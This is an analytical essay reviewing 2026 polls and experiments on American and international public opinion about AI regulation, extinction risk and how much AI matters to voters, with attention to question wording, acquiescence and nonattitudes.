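On regulation, the best-balanced question in these polls is Annenberg's. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center breaks the answers down by party and by what people expect of AI:

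| Group | Number interviewed | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 646 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Independents | 115 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Republicans | 519 | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| Expect a very positive effect | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Expect a somewhat positive effect | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Expect equal good and harm | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Expect a somewhat negative effect | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
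| Expect a very negative effect | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

People who expect harm from AI are much more in favor of regulation. But more than four in ten of those who expect AI to be very good for the country also think the government has done too little. Only 84 people are in that group, so the margin of error is at least ten points. Among those who expect a very negative effect, 12% say there has been too much regulation, the highest share in any of these groups. Some of them may expect harm from the government's involvement, or they may have misread the question.

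In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed a second sample of 1,320 people, including 1,241 (93%) of the original 1,330. Roser includes this second wave among his five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones there too.

Navigator Research worded its question differently from Annenberg but got nearly the same result. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and the heaviest users of AI wanted more. Support among independents was well below support among Democrats in this survey but close to it in Annenberg's, probably because Annenberg interviewed so few independents.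 In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

Support is higher when pollsters describe a measure and ask whether people favor it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 74% said very important. Support is nearly as high for concrete proposals, even though "guardrails" is a vague word that may attract people who would object to most actual laws. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% favored making companies disclose the results of their safety tests. The same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky one.

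Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor and 9% against. This is a weaker test of support than it looks, because 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most of them would see slower development as a benefit. A stronger test would mention higher prices or a medical treatment delayed by years.

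Naming the regulator makes more of a difference. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI itself, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Only about one in ten wanted no regulation, but roughly 61% picked some part of government, far below the 80% or 90% who approve of individual safety measures. The industry's popularity in that poll seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding nine months later that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps some voters think that only the engineers understand the technology. When Navigator Research included independent experts from outside government and industry as an option, people trusted them most. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan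 government agency to regulate AI, a phrase that may reassure people who dislike whichever party is in power.

In a later Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Those answers count against the idea that people are indifferent to regulation, though respondents can call something urgent without giving anything up for it.

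### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In September 2026 Gallup published results from 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

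Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found a similar divide, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans call AI's present impact on society negative, 10% call it positive, and a majority call it mixed. It also ranks the United States among the more pessimistic countries.

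There is less evidence on Britain. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed British and American polling in 2025 and concluded that the two publics "may be more concerned than optimistic" about AI, but they found mixed evidence on whether people feel positive or negative overall. They cautioned against applying their findings to other parts of the world.

The international figures show that the American results do not apply everywhere. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, people with negative feelings about AI are outnumbered. There may be many of them, though, and people who feel positive about AI may still want it regulated. The figures also weaken Sacks's argument about donors. If nervousness extends across Europe and North America and is strongest in rich countries with many AI users, a campaign by American donors explains at best part of the pattern.

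### Extinction: possible, likely or worrying

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those it reached, 38% said very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser takes the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a reasonable reading, but the wording makes it easy to express concern. The question is about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, which falls short of ending it, so a person who thinks the danger is remote but dreadful can honestly say "somewhat concerned".

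Politico's poll that month asked about possibility rather than concern, and 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. People can see that possibility without being terrified of it, but some coverage blurred this distinction. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed close to what such a question can show. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear, and by the end of the week Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror.

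In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters were worried that AI could get out of control and endanger the future of humanity, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Of these questions, this one is closest to what AI researchers mean by existential risk, because it covers both loss of control and humanity's future.

The share drops by more than half when the question is whether extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026) reports the result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, but many more people would presumably have agreed with the title's weaker claim that AI "could" end humanity. In an Economist/YouGov poll taken over almost the same days, 22% of Americans agreed with a claim about AI and 50% disagreed,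 and YouGov concluded that most "don't see AI as an existential threat".

| Poll | Who answered | Wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in Common Dreams, Sept. 2026 | Adults | See a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Yam News, Oct. 2026 | Registered voters | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
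| The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | Registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The Argument's poll came before Coxon's resignation and the other three came after it, so some of the gap could be due to people changing their minds over the summer. But general concern barely moved in those months, and the wording is enough to explain a large difference. Suppose Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 5%. Without contradicting herself, she can tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Politico that she sees a real possibility, Reuters/Ipsos that she is worried, and The Argument that extinction is not likely. Only the first three pollsters would count her as taking the danger seriously.

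The same is true of people who know far more about AI than Denise, such as Hubinger and many of the worried researchers in Grace's survey. Asking what is likely therefore misses many of the people whom critics call doomers, while asking what is possible counts too many people, since even a skeptic like Pinker might allow that something is possible before explaining why he doesn't expect it.

It would be better to ask people for a probability, or whether the danger is large enough for governments to act on. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction a global priority, comes close to the second question. When the research organization Rethink Priorities put the statement to Americans that year, 59% agreed with it. The difference between that 59% and the 73% of 2026 does not show growth, because the first is the share who endorsed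 a policy goal and the second is the share who reported a feeling. The older poll does show that sympathy for the warning was already widespread in the year it first became famous.

Even people who worry about human survival may be thinking more of people misusing AI than of losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The campaigns that LeCun and Sacks attacked focus on the second worry, loss of control.

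The vocal minority claim is therefore wrong about concern in general, at least in the United States. People who worry about AI outnumber enthusiasts in all of these surveys, and they did so before most of the donors, resignations and slogans that critics blame for the concern. For extinction, the claim holds only if "worried" means expecting it to happen. About a quarter of American voters do expect it, which is a large minority.

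## How firm the opinions are

A skeptic can accept these figures and still doubt that they reflect firm opinions. Nine in ten Americans told Verasight that AI companies should have to disclose the results of their safety tests, but people will agree to almost any safety measure a pollster names, because safety sounds good, the question usually mentions no drawbacks, and agreeing requires nothing of them. If the polls have measured only this readiness to agree, the majority for regulating AI could disappear as soon as someone argues the other side.

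### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. But on one question, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as they predicted those of 1958. Converse concluded that a small group had steady views on the matter and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He used the term "nonattitudes" for such answers, which people with no settled opinion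 make up on the spot.

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. But Christopher Achen (1975) argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that much of the change in people's survey answers over time came from vague questions, which a person with a real opinion might reasonably answer differently from one year to the next.

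Nonattitudes should be common on a subject like AI. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025, 31% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, as had 46% of independents (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Many people also have no opinion when the questions become more specific. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, almost all respondents had a view on whether government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% chose "not sure" when offered that answer to a question about whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

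The steady totals in repeated polls can't rule out nonattitudes. If 20 people in 100 move from "too little" to "about right" and 20 others move the opposite way, the totals stay the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026, as Converse's method requires, but its published tables for the two waves give totals, not how each person's answers changed.

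Another test for nonattitudes is whether people's answers are related to their other beliefs, since random answers would not be. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Many Germans were therefore not guessing, although a pattern across the whole sample can't show which people were guessing.

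### Agreeing with anything

Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. In a Pew experiment from the 1990s, 55% of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but 33% chose that statement when Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative.

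The same could happen with AI. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that in June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of them, and 8% disagreed. To check for acquiescence, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample whether they agree with the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such systems before they can demonstrate control. If everyone had a firm view, about 8% would agree. If 30% agreed instead (an invented figure), then about 22% of people (30 − 8) would agree with whichever version they were shown, and firm support for the original statement would be about 60% (82 − 22).

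People do not approve of every kind of AI regulation, however. In Verasight's survey, only 9% thought that regulations drafted by the AI industry would mainly protect the public, while 43% thought they would mainly benefit the companies.

### When people have to choose

A forced choice removes most of the problem, because a person who likes to agree still has to pick one of the options. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI, relied mainly on such questions when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that required safeguards won all six of the pairings in which they appeared:

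| Alternative to required safeguards | Chose safeguards | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Safety standards led by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Local data centers with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |
| No new local data centers | 47% | 38% | 15% |

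The wording helped the winning side. In the first pairing, the safeguards would keep AI from helping anyone build biological weapons and from evading human control. The alternative would leave users responsible for all illegal activity and put no new rules on AI companies. This pairing doesn't mention red tape, slower medical research or competition from China, although the institute writes that it set each option against its strongest objection. Safeguards also benefited from being the moderate choice between doing nothing and a ban. In the data center questions, they came with retraining for workers.

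When the institute did state the objections, support was usually lower but still much higher than opposition. Government testing of AI models had 59% support and 23% opposition after respondents read that it could slow American development and give officials too much influence over companies. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, even though respondents had read that it would slow innovation.

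Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The proposed ban was temporary, lasting until research had proved that more powerful systems would be safe, and 82% of the same voters agreed with a similar statement. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was safeguards. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. Similarly, 57% supported keeping data centers out of the area when the alternative was data centers without AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative included AI rules.

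So these voters' views on particular policies were easy to change, but few of them wanted to leave AI to the companies or the market. At most 24% chose that option on any question that offered it.

The poll used an opt-in web panel, and its results by age are a reason for caution. Only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. But Gallup and Pew found young adults more negative about AI than adults in general. Unreliable answers from young people in opt-in panels, like those in the poll about the Holocaust, may explain part of the difference.

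Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a poll with a fairer question. In September 2026 the company, which funds its polls through subscriptions and advertising, asked 1,074 likely voters whether government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Regulation was the choice of 64%, up from 61% in March, while 26% chose the free market. Annenberg and Navigator Research found 65% and 66% support with quite different questions, so about two-thirds is a better estimate of support for regulation in the United States than the 80% or 90% who approve of individual measures.

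The University of Maryland survey tested whether that support holds after people hear a counterargument. The Program for Public Consultation reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five of the proposals before Congress that the survey described.

### The price of falling behind China

American opponents of strict AI rules most often warn that China will take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about that tradeoff in April 2026. A majority chose stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China, and more Republicans chose them than opposed them. The firm had found much the same in March 2025. A majority in that earlier survey also wanted the United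 States to keep its lead, so indifference to China does not explain the support for rules.

In September, a Politico poll found Americans much less willing to accept a slowdown. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

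Both questions mention losing ground, but Change Research offered stricter rules in return, while Politico asked people to accept a slowdown as well. Most Americans want stricter rules anyway, and a respondent could choose them while doubting that China would really pull ahead. Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, might want every AI model inspected before release and assume that inspections take a few weeks. She would choose the stricter rules in the first poll but might well call a slowdown unacceptable in the second. Events between April and September may also have affected the answers, since by mid-September Trump was attacking calls for a slowdown and his voters had a party line to follow.

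Answers to two other questions fit this explanation. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Voters could choose the careful approach without accepting a Chinese lead. The AI Policy Institute came closer to posing that tradeoff when it asked about safety standards shared with other countries and included the objection that China would continue without restrictions. Support was 55%, the lowest for any proposal in the poll that people could support or oppose, and 26% were opposed.

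Most Americans, then, will accept some risk to the country's lead in AI in exchange for rules, but they are divided if those rules would also slow development.

### A choice in seven countries

It is hard to tell which words people are reacting to in a single trade-off question. In a conjoint experiment, researchers combine features at random into many proposals, then use people's choices to work out how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

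Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for regulating AI in each of three uses, the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of each use. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

A proposal's purpose mattered most, with people choosing safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other features. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points, so people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. This preference is clear but much weaker than the 78% to 8% split in the AI Policy Institute's first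 pairing. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were choosing between two kinds of regulation with attractive aims, which is harder than choosing between safeguards and nothing.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authorities to technology firms, while Brazilians leaned slightly toward the firms.

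Before the experiment, most respondents in every country agreed that AI requires regulation. In the Lundgren and Tallberg analysis, those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more in favor of regulation than the rest. This counts against the idea that the agreement consists mainly of answers from people with no real opinion, because support should then be highest among those who know little about AI. Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation.

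Acquiescence, the tendency to approve of whatever is proposed, is harder to exclude. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulation, but acquiescence would also be expected to produce high ratings. The choices between pairs of proposals avoid that problem, but the respondents came from online panels, the proposals were hypothetical and mentioned no costs, and the survey captured preferences at a single moment.

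### Which party people trust

Americans can say which party they trust more on most long-running political issues, but in the autumn of 2026 polls disagreed about which party they trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. Within a week, Rasmussen Reports found a "significant advantage" for Democrats. Later that month, AP-NORC found the parties nearly level, with 39% of adults trusting neither.

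Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) both show Democrats ahead, by different amounts:

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published Sept. 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
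| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published Sept. 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | Oct. 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The difference between a Republican lead of 2 points and a Democratic lead of 13 is probably too large to be due to chance. Much of it could come from people with no real preference, who pick a party only when pressed. They are more common on AI than on other issues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues. Navigator Research found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

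This shows that party loyalties on AI are unsettled, but people may still know what rules they want without knowing which party would pass them. Rothschild describes Democrats as lacking a unified position and some Republicans as more nuanced than Trump, so "unsure" may be a well-informed answer. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." People are less hesitant to judge the president, who already has a record. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

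General feelings about AI can change within weeks. In September, Navigator found 42% of Americans favorable to AI and 51% unfavorable. In early October the figures were 46% and 45%. Among Republicans, net favorability rose from −1 to +15 points, close to its December 2025 level. Navigator notes that the change came after Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves, though most people had heard little or nothing about it. The alarm that followed Coxon's resignation may also have eased, which would explain the recovery equally well. But most Republicans still told Navigator in October that they wanted more regulation, which means that many of those who had warmed to AI did not share Trump's view of how to govern it.

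If the parties do take clear and opposite positions, some of this agreement may not last. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the magazine The Argument, said in a discussion of its poll that opinion on AI was forming "in real time" and "nothing is stable or stagnant." But Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, says the British public "has already made up its mind". Both could be right, since the British finding is about wanting protection from AI, while Demsas was talking about what voters would think of particular policies such as a universal basic income.

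### What headlines and a lecture can change

Ball and Lennard argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

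The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In all the experiments, participants were much more worried about present harms to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi measured the response to a brief exposure, so their results can't show what happens to someone who reads such headlines every day for a year. They also studied members of the public, while Lennard's complaint is mainly about what executives choose to discuss. Legislators and journalists have limited time, and a hearing about extinction may well take the place of one about fraud.

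An hour of discussion at a Harvard book talk affected some people's views on AI risk more than others'. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the talk, held on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after the event.

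The survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't move at all: 29 gave a higher estimate afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same. How much they moved depended on how familiar they had been with the arguments:

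| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question, however, did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and some of the audience may have given a higher number out of courtesy to Soares. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, so the fall in that row means little. Kestin and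 Soares did not report whether the changes lasted beyond the evening.

Still, random wavering of the kind Converse described would have moved about as many people down as up. The results suggest that views on extinction are least firm among people who have heard little about it, a group that includes much of the general public. Hearing from Pinker instead might have moved these newcomers in the other direction.

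### Why some people rejected the extinction warning

Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and 96% agreed afterward. Agreement was lower among the general public in 2023, at 59% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 70% in a poll of voters that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute. It was about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

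Rethink Priorities followed up in 2023 by putting the statement to new respondents and asking them to explain their answers in their own words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31% who disagreed:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
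| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason was partly a reaction to the statement's wording, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change as more urgent, and younger people were more likely than older people to say that something else mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). A person can think other problems matter more and still want AI regulated. Some people who rejected the idea of extinction still said that AI needed careful use and monitoring.

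The people who answered "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", one of them explained. Some of them might answer differently now that AI systems do a day's work for a programmer, but they would have a reason to change their minds, so the change wouldn't show that their first answer was a nonattitude. The belief that people can always switch a computer off may be more durable, since it rests on an idea of what computers are, not on how capable they were in 2023.

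Nearly all of those who disagreed could say why. Rethink Priorities did not formally sort the comments of those who agreed, but found them less informative because many just repeated that AI was a risk. Some of these people may have agreed only because respondents tend to agree with survey statements, but a person can also be quite sure that something is dangerous and have little to say about it.

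## Where AI ranks when issues compete

People can be quite sure that government should regulate AI and still vote on something else. The apathy claim rests mostly on polls that compare AI with prices, health care and war, because AI usually ranks far down the list. How far down depends on how the pollster sets up the comparison. In American polls from the last weeks of the 2026 campaign and just after it, the share of people who said that AI or its data centers mattered to their vote ranged from 1% to 57%.

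### Four ways to measure salience

Concern about AI appears highest when pollsters read out a list of issues and ask people to rate each one separately. The percentages can then add up to far more than 100%.

Fewer people pick an issue when pollsters ask for the one or two that matter most, because it then has to beat nearly all the others. Suppose every voter put prices first and AI second. All of them could rate AI as very important, and all would include it in their top two, but none would choose it as their top issue.

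Another method is to show people two issues at a time, ask which matters more, and combine thousands of answers into a ranking. With 39 issues there are 741 possible pairs, so each person judges only a few. This method can separate issues that hardly anyone would put first, but it doesn't measure what share of the public cares about each one. An issue can rank last even if people care a great deal about it.

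Pollsters can also ask without a list, as Gallup does when it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. People then mention whatever is already on their minds, whereas a list reminds them of other things they care about. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center tested both formats by asking voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy. Without the list, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. An open question therefore lowers the numbers for issues that would have been on the list and raises them for issues that would not.

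When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain an open question about the likely causes of human extinction, about 9% named AI. A far larger share of Americans say they are worried about AI causing extinction when a pollster raises the possibility. Even the British question prompted people to think about extinction, so AI would presumably come up less often if people were asked to name a national problem. But the 9% reflects which dangers people think of first, and someone who thinks of nuclear war first may also worry about AI.

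### When people can name several issues

In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 US adults from October 8 to 12, 2026, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war in Iran 64%. The margin of error was 3.9 points, so the true figure for AI is probably between 31% and 39%. AI ranks far behind these issues, but a third of American adults is still about 90 million people, far more than any issue public (the group of people who care intensely about a particular issue).

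The same survey asked what the next Congress should concentrate on. About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living and 7 in 10 for ending the war (Sanders and Catalini 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). Investigating the Trump administration was a high priority for about as many voters as AI laws were, and ending military aid to Israel was one for only about 3 in 10, although Americans argue fiercely about both issues.

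Roughly two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and about four in ten want Congress to give AI laws a high priority. If everyone in the second group also belongs to the first, then about six in ten of those who want more regulation consider it pressing, and the rest would like Congress to act but can wait. The four-in-ten figure also matches the Fox News poll from May, in which 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent.

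Gallup set a higher bar in its October 1 to 19 survey of registered voters, counting only those who called an issue "extremely important" to their vote for Congress. For data center construction, that share was 30%, according to EconoTimes. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, and that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues. Gallup's figure for the war was 47%, 17 points lower than AP-NORC's in the same month. Some of that gap may come from interviewing registered voters instead of all adults, but much of it probably comes from the word "extremely". Pew used the milder "very important", and 84% of registered voters described the economy that way, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

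The same effect explains why two surveys of people who voted appear to conflict. The NBC News exit poll reported 56%, while about 1 in 4 voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centers crucial. NBC's 56% combines 23% who said "crucial" with 33% who said "major", as Lundry shows, so both polls found that about a quarter of voters considered the issue crucial. The polls may not be fully independent, though. The firm SSRS conducted the AP poll for a group of news organizations that included NBC and CBS, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

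Most voters rated several issues as at least major factors in this election, so that rating did little to set an issue apart. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

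### When people have to choose

The AP Voter Poll also asked its respondents, about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, to name the single most important issue facing the country. About 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). Immigration and health care got about 1 in 10 each, and few chose crime or foreign policy, according to EconoTimes. That leaves at most about a tenth of voters for every other issue, including AI.

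In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the days before the election, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top factor in their vote, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration. That leaves a similar share, 13%, for everything else. Neither poll shows how many of the remaining respondents named AI. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called data centers the most important issue facing the country, Reason reports.

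Other issues also lose most of their support when people have to choose one:

| Issue | Among the most important for their vote (AP-NORC, adults) | Most important issue facing the country (voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | About 40% (AP Voter Poll) |
| Health care | 69% | About 10% (AP Voter Poll) |
| War in Iran | 64% | Few chose foreign policy (AP Voter Poll) |
| AI | 35% | 3% chose AI data centers (NBC News) |

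When issues compete, the economy keeps nearly half of its share and health care keeps about a seventh. The war's share falls to almost nothing, although about 7 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make ending the war a high priority.

Part of the drop comes from limiting people to one choice. AP-NORC's five figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues. If each person could choose only one, and the choices were split in proportion to these figures, AI would get 35 ÷ 337, or about 10%. It would get less on a longer list. The rest of the drop comes from how people rank the issues. Most people who name AI as important also name the economy, and most of them put the economy first.

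In TrueDot.ai's survey of 1,952 registered voters on October 29, the 3% who chose data centers as the most important issue in their vote put them 14th of 15 issues, as Lundry reports. But when TrueDot.ai asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10% picked data centers, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs. Some people evidently want the government to deal with data centers even though something else decided their vote. (The second question may also have allowed more than one answer.)

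The lowest figure is Cygnal's 1%, which its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, gave at a webinar on November 10. Mills gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size, so the figure is somewhat uncertain, but it is consistent with the 3% in the other two polls. Buchanan also said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies, so they probably have some interest in regulating AI.

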